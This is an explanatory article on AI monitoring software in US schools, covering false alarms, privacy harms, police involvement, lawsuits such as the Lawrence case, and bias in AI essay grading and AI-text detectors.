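Monitoring software scans private drafts and diaries as well as schoolwork. It sometimes finds a student who needs help, but it also raises many false alarms. In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials dismissed almost two-thirds of the alerts they received over ten months.

Schools have turned to this software partly because they have too few psychologists, counsellors and social workers to notice every student at risk, according to *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide*, a 2024 RAND commentary. In national surveys from summer 2025, reported in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in hand*, 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school monitored students' online activity, but only half of parents did. The surveys also counted programs that let a teacher watch students' screens,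 so some of these schools may not scan writing for signs of danger.

### From a sentence to an alert

Suppose a sixteen-year-old is at home at 11 p.m., writing a short story on her school laptop. Her narrator says she wants to die. The student hasn't shown the story to anyone.

Whether the software picks up that line depends first on what it can access. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring to American schools. Some companies connect to the accounts a school provides, such as Google Workspace, and scan the emails, chats and documents in them. This monitoring can continue on the student's family computer if she logs in to her school account there. Others install software on the school's laptop or in its web browser, which can also cover searches and websites. Twelve of the 14 said they monitored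 students around the clock, wherever the students were. But a district may not use everything a company offers. In the 2025 survey, half the teachers at schools with monitoring said it ran only during school hours.

The table compares three well-known products, mostly from what the companies' websites stated in 2024.

| | Gaggle | GoGuardian | Lightspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | School accounts | School accounts and software on school devices | Software on school devices and direct links to other systems |
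| Runs at night and at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers students' own devices | Yes, through school accounts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Company staff review flags | Yes, according to journalists, but not found on its website | Yes | Yes |
| Company may contact police itself | Yes, after hours | Not stated | Not stated |

Monitoring software can flag writing that a student never sends. A journalist who investigated Gaggle told KNKX (2025), a radio station in Washington State, that the software monitors essentially anything a student types, at school or at home. Deleted text may be flagged too. A student in West Palm Beach, Florida, told the Associated Press a story she had heard while interviewing a teacher for the school newspaper. Two other students had typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it, but Lightspeed still detected it, and "they were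 taken away like five minutes later", she said in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025).

The simplest way for the software to pick out worrying text is to match words against a list. GoGuardian began this way and produced thousands of unnecessary alerts, so in 2018 it added AI to improve accuracy, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018). Gaggle's AI also uses a list of blocked words, covering profanity, self-harm, violence, bullying and drugs, according to Cai's *Beyond the Classroom* (2026). Districts can customise such lists. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, warns that districts could add subjects unrelated to safety, and it has sued a Texas district that refused to disclose the words it monitors.

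If Gaggle's program flags the story, it sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers. Cai describes three levels of seriousness, and Gaggle contacts the school immediately about the highest, which covers threats such as suicide or violence. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle phones school officials when danger seems imminent. If nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student. A reviewer who mistook the story for a suicide note could cause the police to visit the student's home in the middle of the night. Districts that use GoGuardian's Beacon often arrange such checks with local police themselves, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*.

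The school usually decides when to tell parents about an alert. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, estimated that the district contacted parents immediately in about half of cases. Six of the 14 companies offer parents a way to see their own child's alerts.

Human review is less common than Gaggle's process might suggest. O'Daffer and colleagues found that only six companies mentioned a review team, and they did not count Gaggle among them. But Bryan and Lurye describe Gaggle's reviewers, and Education Week (2021) had also reported that the company used them. The researchers probably missed them because they relied on websites. A district therefore can't rely on a website to find out who will read its students' writing.

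Some software removes content before anyone at the school sees it. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged photography students' pictures as nudity, and the images disappeared from their school accounts. Students who had backups showed that it was a false alarm. According to an account quoted by EFF, a digital-rights group, administrators could not see the flagged images, so a student without a backup had no way to prove her innocence. The district later adjusted the settings.

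### Why rare dangers produce so many false alarms

Even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms, because almost everything students write is harmless. Suppose a program scans one million items, of which 100 are dangerous. If it catches 90% of the dangerous items and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 90 dangerous items and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
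|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The share of flags that are real is:

90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%, or about one in twelve

If a program scans a million items, 100 of them dangerous, and flags 90% of the dangerous items and 0.1% of the harmless ones, it classifies 99.9% of the items correctly. A vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99.9% accurate. But it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and only 90 real flags, because almost all the items are harmless. If 10,000 of the million items were dangerous, the same program would produce 9,000 real flags and about 990 false alarms, so about nine flags in ten would be real.

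A newer language model may handle context better than the older programs. If it made only a tenth as many mistakes on harmless items, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every 90 correct flags, so more than half its flags would still be false. The company could instead make the program less sensitive, but the program would then miss more students in danger.

Human review can help in a similar way. Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the real flags. The school then receives about 100 false alarms and 81 real ones, so 45% of its alerts are real. The mistaken dismissals also raise the number of missed dangers from 10 to 19, and the reviewers, who are strangers to the students, read about 1,000 harmless pieces of private writing.

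How well human review works depends on how much time and information reviewers have. Cai reports criticism that Gaggle expects low-paid contract reviewers to process hundreds of incidents an hour. At 300 an hour, a reviewer has 12 seconds per incident. That may be enough to recognise song lyrics, but the reviewer can't know that an English teacher assigned a short story about grief, which someone at the school could find out by asking one question.

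### What happened in Lawrence, Vancouver and Polk County

According to district records obtained by the Associated Press, Gaggle alerted Lawrence officials to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. The officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Natasha Torkzaban, a former student who has since joined a lawsuit against the district, said that when she edited a friend's college essay, the software flagged her because the essay contained the words "mental health".

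These figures count the alerts that reached the school after any review by Gaggle, so they can't be compared directly with the one-in-twelve example. They also leave out how many harmless items the software scanned and how many dangerous ones it missed. The officials' judgement could be wrong in either direction. For example, a student asked about a worrying message may deny that anything is wrong.

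In Vancouver, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students, or about 10% of enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four students, perhaps because students there write more fiction and poetry. One student there, Bryn Foster, had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She told the reporters she was glad the school was being careful, but that it could be "a bit much".

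The reporters could read what students had written because the district, responding to a records request, mistakenly sent them links to almost 3,500 student documents with names included. Anyone could open the links without a password. The documents contained poems, college essays, conversations with chatbots, and messages about suicide and addiction. Gaggle now requires a login, but only after the first 72 hours. It says staff who receive an alert on their phones at night need to open it quickly. That is reasonable in an emergency, but it leaves the most sensitive writing exposed for three days.

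Alert totals alone are weak evidence of how well a product works. The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. The much smaller Vancouver district had alerts about more than four times that many students in a single year. Polk's programme may have received only the most urgent alerts, or the districts may have used different settings.

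### Does monitoring prevent suicides?

Counsellors who support the software cite students they would otherwise have missed. The Vancouver counsellor, who received three or four alerts a month, said families often did not know their child was struggling. Chele Pierce, who works at a high school in the same district, said even a less serious alert gave her a chance to meet a student and build a relationship. In Lawrence, officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

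A former superintendent near Seattle described a middle-school student, possibly a trafficking victim, who used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing they would see anything written on the school's system. School staff and health-care providers interviewed for a 2023 RAND report also described cases in which alerts had helped, according to K-12 Dive. Many parents would accept a few awkward conversations about short stories if one alert saved a child's life. But these accounts can't show how often that happens, or whether a friend or teacher would have noticed anyway.

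The companies report much larger numbers. Gaggle said it saved 1,408 lives in a single year, according to Education Week. Gaggle counted cases that districts reported back and messages that contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. A student with a plan is in real danger, but she might never have attempted suicide, or something other than the alert may have stopped her. Gaggle also reported more than 235,000 alerts about self-harm and violence in the 2020–21 school year, according to District Administration. If both figures cover the same year, the company counted one saved life for roughly every 170 alerts. EFF says Gaggle claimed to have saved 5,790 lives from 2018 to 2023 and calls the company's measure "shaky".

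GoGuardian claims that youth suicide rates are 26% lower in counties that use its software, but those counties could also have more money or better mental-health care. Its most striking example is Neosho, Missouri, where an average of two students a year died by suicide before the district adopted the program, and none did in the following four years. If two deaths a year had been the normal rate, the chance of four years without any would be about 0.03%. But districts often look for new safety measures after an unusually bad period, and deaths would probably have fallen anyway. Neosho may also have improved its counselling at the same time.

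*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, a study of data from the monitoring company Bark, including school alerts, links warning signs in students' online activity to later suicide-related behaviour. This supports the idea that students' writing contains useful warnings, but the study didn't test whether telling a school about them prevents deaths.

Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates or reduces violence. A convincing study could randomly choose some districts to get the software a year before others, then compare what happened to the students. Because suicides are rare, the study would need to include a very large number of districts or count more common outcomes, such as hospital visits for self-harm.

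There is also no published, independent figure for how many students in danger the software misses. Schools check the writing it flags, but researchers looking for misses would have to read a sample of the writing it didn't flag, or go back through the accounts of students who later harmed themselves. Both would intrude further on students' privacy, although a small study with consent might be worth it.

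Districts may find it most useful to compare monitoring with other ways to spend the money. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three school years, about the price of one extra counsellor. No study has compared the two. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, told the reporters that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors to respond.

### What students stop writing, and what others learn about them

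Monitoring can discourage students from looking for help. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, after she learned about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. Cai cites research in which more than half of monitored students held back their true thoughts online. Self-censorship also makes the software less useful, since the students with the most to hide have the most reason to write elsewhere. The Vancouver counsellor noticed that students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them.

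Students who have only a school laptop have a harder time avoiding monitoring, so it probably affects poorer families more. Parents may not be able to opt out either. Zoe's father asked whether she could bring her own computer to school, and the district refused. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, argues that school computers are the wrong place for "open free expression" and that a school may be liable if a student makes a threat on one. His argument is stronger for a message to a classmate than for a private search at home.

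An alert can also reveal a student's sexuality or gender identity. In the documents that Vancouver released, at least six students were potentially outed to school officials. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 13% of students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Several students may have described the same case, so the share of students outed is probably much smaller.

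According to *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025), Gaggle stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in 2023. This removes the most obvious cause of outing, but self-harm alerts can still out students, because a student who writes about self-harm may explain in the same message that her parents won't accept her. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. In 2023, the board voted to stop using Gaggle, although most staff had found it helpful.

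### When an alert leads to punishment or the police

Companies sell the software mainly as a way to help students, but schools also use it to discipline them. In the center's 2022 survey, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had helped identify students for discipline, Education Week (2022) reported. Only 54% said it had connected students with a counsellor, therapist or social worker.

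The center also found that 44% of teachers knew of students whom police had contacted because of monitoring. Every teacher in a school may know about the same incident, so this figure doesn't measure the share of students contacted. Where monitoring continued after school hours, 37% of teachers said police received the after-hours alerts directly. Education Week (2023) reported that special-education teachers and teachers in schools that receive federal money for poorer pupils were more likely to know of a student whom police had contacted. The 2025 survey found that discipline, police contact and outing remained significant problems but had not become more common since 2023–24.

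The arrest of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee in August 2023 shows what can go wrong. Friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied in a chat linked to her school email, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her family's lawsuit, officers strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

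Her mother blames software that flags words regardless of context. Patterson blames the school's response, which he wished had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". Both have a point. The sentence read as a threat on its own, so a school would reasonably want to see it, but anyone who read the rest of the chat could have recognised an offensive joke. Tennessee had also just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which made it harder for staff to ask questions first.

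Mental health alerts can also lead to force. Polk County's nearly 500 alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in serious danger, and hospitalisation may have saved their lives. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organisation, said many children remember such examinations as traumatic rather than helpful. The figures don't include how the students were doing afterwards.

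Districts can settle some of this before they buy the software. Jim Siegl of the Future of Privacy Forum told Mollenkamp that a district that doesn't read its contract carefully may unknowingly authorise the company to give students' data to the police. A contract could let the company call the police directly only when danger is imminent, and require it to try several named members of staff first. The district would then need someone available to answer those calls overnight.

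## What limits do constitutional rights place on monitoring?

A public school that scans students' writing has to respect the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment, which protects speech, even if it hires a private company to do the scanning. But neither amendment clearly forbids this kind of monitoring. The Supreme Court's main decisions on students' rights concern the search of a purse, armbands worn in protest and a Snapchat post, and lower courts have only begun to consider software that reads every student's files.

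### Searching one student and scanning all of them

*New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) began when a teacher reported a fourteen-year-old for smoking in a school toilet. She denied it, so an assistant vice-principal opened her purse and found cigarettes. He also noticed rolling papers, searched further, and found marijuana and signs that she was selling it. The Supreme Court upheld the search. It held that school officials don't need a warrant, but that a search must meet two conditions:

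- It must be justified at its start, which normally means that officials have reasonable grounds to suspect it will turn up evidence that the student broke the law or a school rule.
- It must be reasonable in scope, so the methods must fit the purpose and must not be too intrusive for the student's age and sex and the suspected offence.

Scanning every account does not fit this test well. Nobody suspected the sixteen-year-old with the short story of anything before the software scanned it, so the scan would fail the first condition. The test also concerns evidence of wrongdoing, while much monitoring is meant to detect signs of suicide, which breaks no school rule.

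*T.L.O.* fits better once the software has flagged a story, because the counsellor who opens it then has a reason to look at that student's work. The reason may be weak, since many alerts are false alarms, but reasonable suspicion doesn't require that a danger be more likely than not. It would be harder to justify reading the rest of the student's account because of one line. The scan that produced the flag still needs its own legal basis.

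Under the "special needs" exception, courts can allow some searches without suspicion when government has a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement. The Supreme Court used this exception to uphold random drug tests for school athletes in *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995) and for students in other extracurricular activities in *Board of Education v. Earls* (2002). Judges weigh the student's privacy interest, how intrusive the search is, how serious and immediate the school's concern is, and how well the search addresses that concern.

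The choice of test could decide a case, because a universal scan almost automatically fails *T.L.O.* but could pass the special-needs test. Besser and Bolek, the lawyers for a college student who objected to a webcam scan of his bedroom, recognised this. In *Plaintiff's motion for summary judgment*, they argued under *T.L.O.* that the scan was not justified at its start. The judge replied that *T.L.O.* was the wrong test because the university had not suspected anyone, and applied the four factors of the special-needs test instead.

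A school would have a strong argument on some of these factors. Suicide and violence are serious concerns, and the Supreme Court accepts that children in a school's care have less privacy than adults. But a drug test reveals much less than a diary. A student can also avoid the test by not joining a team, while she can hardly do her schoolwork without a school account. The schools in *Vernonia* and *Earls* did not give the results to the police, but some schools that use monitoring software do involve the police. The lack of independent evidence that monitoring prevents suicides could also count against a school, although the Constitution does not require the school to use the least intrusive method.

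### Speech that nobody else has heard

In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), the Supreme Court sided with students suspended for wearing black armbands to protest the Vietnam War. A school may restrict student speech that substantially disrupts school, that officials can reasonably predict will do so, or that invades other people's rights. A story that a student has shown to no one is very unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

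Scanning a student's story with monitoring software doesn't directly restrict what the student writes. Students write less freely when they expect someone to read their work, but courts do not always accept that harm as enough to support a First Amendment challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilians because the plaintiffs had shown no injury more specific than being discouraged from speaking. Students therefore have a stronger case if the software removes their work or the school punishes them for it.

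*Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021) limits schools' power to punish students for what they say away from school. A girl who had failed to make the varsity cheerleading squad posted a vulgar message on Snapchat at the weekend, and her school suspended her from the junior squad for a year. The Court ruled for the girl for three reasons, which Dunn (2026) summarises in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*. Off campus, parents rather than schools are usually responsible for a child. A school that could regulate speech both on and off campus would have power over everything a student says. Schools also have an interest in teaching students to use their freedom of speech.

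Under *Mahanoy*, schools can still respond to threats and serious bullying, wherever they happen. The decision leaves open whether a student who types on a school laptop in her bedroom is off campus. The Court noted that even the girl's side would have treated speech on school laptops as on-campus speech, but it declined to set a general rule.

### The Lawrence case

In August 2025, nine current and former students at two high schools sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over its use of Gaggle, a monitoring tool. Most were student journalists. According to AALRR, a law firm that represents school districts, the plaintiffs want damages, an order to stop the monitoring and a declaration that it is unconstitutional.

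Some of the students had been objecting for more than a year. The Student Press Law Center's *Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district* (2025) reports that they told administrators Gaggle was collecting confidential reporting material from their Google Drives. They also complained that it blocked flagged emails. Administrators agreed to exempt student journalists, but the students allege that the district never honoured the exemption, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026). The school board renewed Gaggle's contract on 8 July 2024 despite a letter from the students' lawyer demanding that the district stop, according to *Victory court notes journalism advisers legal protections* (2025) in The Budget, the student newspaper.

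The table separates what each side says from what the judge, Kathryn Vratil, has decided.

| Issue | Students' claim | District's answer | Decision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Scanning their files violates the Fourth Amendment | Students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on school-owned platforms | The claim continues, with no ruling on whether the scanning is lawful |
| Speech | The software seized artwork and journalism | It only quarantined material temporarily, and students could use an unmonitored alternative | The claim continues, with no ruling on whether the seizures are lawful |
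| News coverage | The principal told the newspaper's adviser that students could not cover the lawsuit | The principal says students may report on any topic | The judge refused an emergency order and noted that the district had withdrawn the ban |
| Change of software | The new product continues the same practice | The Gaggle contract has ended, so the court should dismiss part of the case | The change does not end the case |
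| Public records | The district did not properly answer requests | The requests were improper while the court had paused evidence-gathering | The district broke state law and must pay the students' legal costs |

In its *Memorandum and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas refused to act on the emergency request, made two weeks into the case, before hearing from the school district. It found no evidence that officials intended to bring back the ban on coverage. It also noted that Kansas law protects journalism advisers who refuse to censor students. State law can therefore give a student newspaper more definite protection than the Constitution does.

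Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* describes a later filing in which the district argues in its defence that Gaggle and its replacement "merely flagged and temporarily quarantined" material that might be a problem. Whether doing so restricted speech may depend on how long the software held each file and how students could get it back. Losing access to a picture for a week matters little to a photographer whose exhibition is a month away, but a newspaper may miss its deadline because of the same delay.

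The district also says students could have used Microsoft 365, which it provided with equivalent features and no monitoring. This helps its free speech argument, because students had somewhere else to write, provided they knew about it and their teachers accepted work from it. But it weakens the argument that monitoring is necessary for safety, because a suicide note written in Microsoft Word would not have triggered an alert.

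The privacy defence is probably more important, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply unless there has been a search. If a student has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a school account, scanning it is not a search, and the court doesn't have to decide whether the scan was reasonable. A clear warning makes that expectation harder to prove. But an account can hold a diary or a reporter's notes, which are still personal even though the school owns the system.

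Finally, the district says the Children's Internet Protection Act permitted its software and perhaps required it. But the FCC says the Act doesn't require tracking, and a federal law can't authorise a search that the Constitution forbids.

In autumn 2025, the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product, without an announcement or a board vote. It then argued that part of the lawsuit should be dismissed because the Gaggle contract had ended. Vratil rejected this argument on 8 April 2026, writing that apart from changing products, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior", according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. If she had accepted it, a district could have avoided a ruling by changing vendors whenever someone sued.

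In the same decision, Vratil dismissed the school board as a defendant, because it is not legally separate from the district, along with the principal and assistant principal. The district had argued that the two men had qualified immunity, which protects public employees from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. It is hard to show that a right is clearly established when so few courts have ruled on school monitoring.

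She also dismissed graduates' requests for an injunction and a declaration because the district no longer monitors them, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). Students who sue often face this problem. Someone who was starting her last year of school when the case began in August 2025 will have left well before the trial. It therefore helps to have younger plaintiffs and to ask for damages as well as a change of policy.

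The First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district remain. The April decision did not settle whether the monitoring was constitutional, so the claims' survival does not suggest that the students will win. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* reports that the trial is set for 4 January 2027 and that the court expects it to last eight to ten days. A jury will hear the claims unless the two sides settle or the judge decides them first.

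### An email that nobody sent

*Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, an Arizona case, is about punishment based on monitoring. According to the family, a high-school student, N.M., was at home using his school Chromebook to write to his English teacher about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes. In the last, which he read aloud to his mother, he demanded a better grade "or I shoot up da skool". He never sent it, but Gaggle captured it, and the principal phoned his mother within an hour. She explained that it was a joke. AALRR reports that the school suspended him for ten days and required counselling.

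The case was in the US District Court for Arizona, as number 4:25-cv-00377, according to the court's stamp on a brief from 9 October 2025. AALRR also calls it a federal lawsuit. Dunn, writing in September 2026, places it in a state trial court, which could be correct only if the case had since moved, and he does not mention a move.

*Amicus Curiae Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Plaintiffs' Opposition* (Cope, 2025) urges the court not to dismiss the case. It disputes the district's argument that anything a student writes with a school device or account counts as on-campus speech. Marana students may decline a Chromebook, but they must have a school Google account, which the district monitors around the clock with Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly. Under the district's argument, anything a student writes in that account from the family computer on a Sunday would count as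 on-campus speech.

Dunn thinks N.M. has a strong case under *Mahanoy* because he was at home with a parent and showed restraint by not sending the message. The district had warned students that it scans their email and may punish them for objectionable messages. Dunn would accept that rule for emails a student sends, but he thinks punishing a student for a deleted draft is very different. *Tinker* seems to support him, since a joke that only the boy's mother heard could not disrupt the school until the school's own software reported it.

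But federal law in Arizona is less favourable to students than *Mahanoy* alone suggests. In *McNeil v. Sherwood School District* (2019), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Arizona's federal courts upheld the expulsion of an Oregon student over a hit list in his private journal. He had shown it to no one, and his mother found it. That decision came before *Mahanoy*. The student had also named particular people and had access to guns, so N.M.'s lawyers can argue that one deleted joke is a much weaker sign of danger. The district can reply that a principal who receives such an alert doesn't yet know the student was joking.

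Courts could sensibly distinguish between checking on a student and punishing him. A threat to shoot people at school would justify a phone call to his mother even if almost all such messages are jokes, because people could die if the school ignored a real one. Once she has explained the context, that danger is a much weaker reason for a ten-day suspension. Dunn described the case as still pending in September 2026, so the courts have not yet said whether they accept this distinction.

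### Finding out what the software does

Students can't easily challenge monitoring if they don't know which software a school uses or what it looks for. On 30 October 2025, student journalists in Lawrence used the Kansas Open Records Act to request records on the change to ManagedMethods, including contracts, costs, internal messages and what had happened to Gaggle's data.

The district said that the requests could cover about 10,000 documents and that processing them would cost almost $13,000. It also argued that the requests were an improper way to get evidence for the lawsuit. Vratil ruled in April that the district had broken the Act by failing to respond properly, and in June that it had not acted in good faith. The superintendent had testified that she was worried about students' privacy and the size of the requests. Vratil noted that the law already lets agencies remove sensitive details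 and object to unreasonable requests. She said the district had taken months to explain itself and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing".

On 27 July she ordered the district to pay $112,425 in lawyers' fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). The order is the students' clearest win so far, but it rests on state law and does not address whether the monitoring is constitutional.

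The Knight First Amendment Institute was less successful in Texas, where it sued the Grapevine-Colleyville district on 12 March 2025 over withheld monitoring records. The district claimed that state law exempted the information from disclosure. On 12 March 2026, the trial court ruled for the district without a trial, and the Institute's *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District* now lists the case as concluded.

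The two results are compatible, because the Kansas district lost over how it handled the requests, while the Texas district relied on an exemption. But the Texas result makes some constitutional claims harder to bring. If a district flagged words connected with one side of a political debate, students could argue viewpoint discrimination. Without the list of words, they would have to guess what was flagged from the alerts they happened to hear about.

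### Room scans and adult students

Colleges have faced a similar dispute over software that supervises online exams. On 17 February 2021, Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio, emailed chemistry student Aaron Ogletree about two hours before an exam to say that a proctor would check his surroundings. He replied that confidential tax documents were lying around his work area and that he didn't have time to secure them. At the start of the exam, the proctor asked him to show his bedroom on his webcam, and he did. The scan took less than a minute, but other students taking the test could see it, and the university's vendor kept the recording.

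In August 2022, a federal judge ruled that the scan violated the Fourth Amendment. In the amended opinion, *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2022), he first considered whether the scan was a search. The university argued that room scans were routine and that students rarely objected. The judge answered that a widespread practice can still intrude on the home, where Fourth Amendment protection is strongest. He also refused to extend *City of Ontario v. Quon*, a Supreme Court case about messages on an employer's equipment, to students. That refusal could help students who challenge the scanning of their school accounts, but Ogletree had a much stronger claim to privacy in his bedroom than students have in those accounts.

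The judge then applied the four special-needs factors. The university's interest in preventing cheating counted in its favour, but the privacy of the home, the short notice, and a policy that left scans to individual instructors' discretion counted against it. The university also had little evidence that scans worked. A student could, for example, keep notes in another room, because the rules did not require him to stay on camera throughout. The order protected only Ogletree, since no other student had complained.

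The ruling no longer stands. On 4 December 2023, the federal appeals court granted Cleveland State's request to vacate (cancel) the judgment and told the lower court to dismiss the complaint, according to *Room Scans FAQs* (2022, since updated) by the exam-software company Honorlock. The docket on PacerMonitor (2023) confirms that the appeal closed that day. Benne explains in *The Constitution and Online Exams* that the reasons were procedural, so the appeals court did not decide whether room scans are constitutional. Other judges may still find the 2022 reasoning persuasive, but no court has to follow it.

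The ruling had already changed what some universities did. Kent State, also in Ohio, disabled room scans in two products and banned them in a third, according to The Kent Stater's *Kent State changes remote testing policy in response to federal ruling*. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Online exam proctoring guidance for faculty* let instructors keep using proctoring software but discouraged scans of private homes. Cleveland State itself told students that scans might still be required. Private colleges had less reason to react, because the ruling depended on Cleveland State being a public institution, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university's use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* points out.

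The school drug-testing cases rely on the school's temporary custody of children whom the law requires to attend. Ogletree was an adult who had chosen to enrol, so the judge saw little reason to reduce the protection of his home. A public college that scanned every student's account for signs of suicide risk would face the same difficulty. It could cite its interest in preventing deaths, but it could not claim to be standing in for parents.

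College students' speech has stronger protection too. In *Papish v. Board of Curators of the University of Missouri* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a state university could not expel a graduate student over the indecent content of a newspaper the student distributed. A college would therefore find it harder than a high school to punish a student for a crude joke its software found in a draft, but it could still act on a genuine threat.

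Being an adult can also weaken a student's case, because an adult can consent to a search. The judge in Ohio said students give up some privacy by enrolling, and that in normal times they might choose a course with in-person exams. Ogletree alleged that his health kept him from taking exams in person during the pandemic, though the university later said it had offered him a test on campus. His case never settled whether he had consented by turning the camera around the room. Benne argues that courts should consider the power teachers have over students, and find consent only if the student knew he could refuse. The proctor in Ogletree's case testified that she would have let a student who refused take the exam and would have told the professor, but she knew of no university policy on refusals.

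## May an AI system judge a student or predict failure?

An AI system may usually advise on a decision about a student, as long as a person makes the decision. Schools and colleges apply this limit to software that marks work, detects AI-written text, monitors online exams or predicts who will drop out. The person can correct the software's mistakes only if they can recognise them. Some schools go further than requiring a human decision. New York City, for example, keeps AI out of grading and placement altogether.

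### Automated grading

Older essay-scoring software learns from essays that people have already marked. It measures features such as length, vocabulary and grammar, and finds the combination that best reproduces the human marks. A language model can work without that training. A teacher gives it the essay and the marking criteria, and it proposes a mark with an explanation.

The limit is often stricter when the mark counts towards a student's grade. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which interpret the EU's AI Act, treat software as high-risk if it proposes marks that count towards a final grade, but not if it only gives feedback on practice work. Practice software becomes high-risk when a teacher uses its end-of-unit reports to help decide grades. So a college that buys a writing tutor for practice also has to control how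 its instructors use the reports.

In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024), Johnson and Zhang had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. On a six-point scale, the model's marks averaged about 0.9 points lower than human marks overall, but about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students. If a school added 0.9 points to every mark to correct the overall difference, Asian American students' marks would still be about 0.2 points below the human marks on average. Newer models may do better, but a school would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

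Human marks are an imperfect standard because markers have biases, and software that learns from their marks can copy those biases. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, cite earlier research in which grading systems gave Black students lower scores than white students for equivalent essays.

### Detecting AI-written text

Many detectors measure how predictable each word in a text is from the words before it, because language models tend to produce likely words. Other detectors are trained on large collections of human and machine writing to distinguish the two. Both methods produce an estimate, and the essay itself may contain nothing that proves who wrote it.

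For that reason, the usual limit is that a flag may start an inquiry but can't settle it. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (Chowdhury and Khan, 2026) recommends that colleges rely less on detectors, and that those still using them tell students the error rates, allow appeals and have a person review each case. In its survey of 20 staff and students, 15 said their institution relied heavily on detection software, but only four had high confidence in the software's accuracy and fairness. The sample is too small to represent universities in general.

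The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the non-native speakers' essays as AI-written, but very few of the eighth-graders'. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which makes their writing more predictable and so more likely to be flagged. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the false-alarm rate fell to about 12%.

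Some detectors have since improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no mistakes on medium and long texts. The texts included news articles and restaurant reviews, so the result doesn't show how accurate the detector is on coursework by second-language students.

Even a low error rate adds up over a degree. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and a student hands in 40. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be:

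1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

The detector's mistakes probably fall repeatedly on the same students. It would never flag most honest students, but it might keep flagging a few whose writing style looks predictable, and an instructor could easily take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

### Remote exam proctoring

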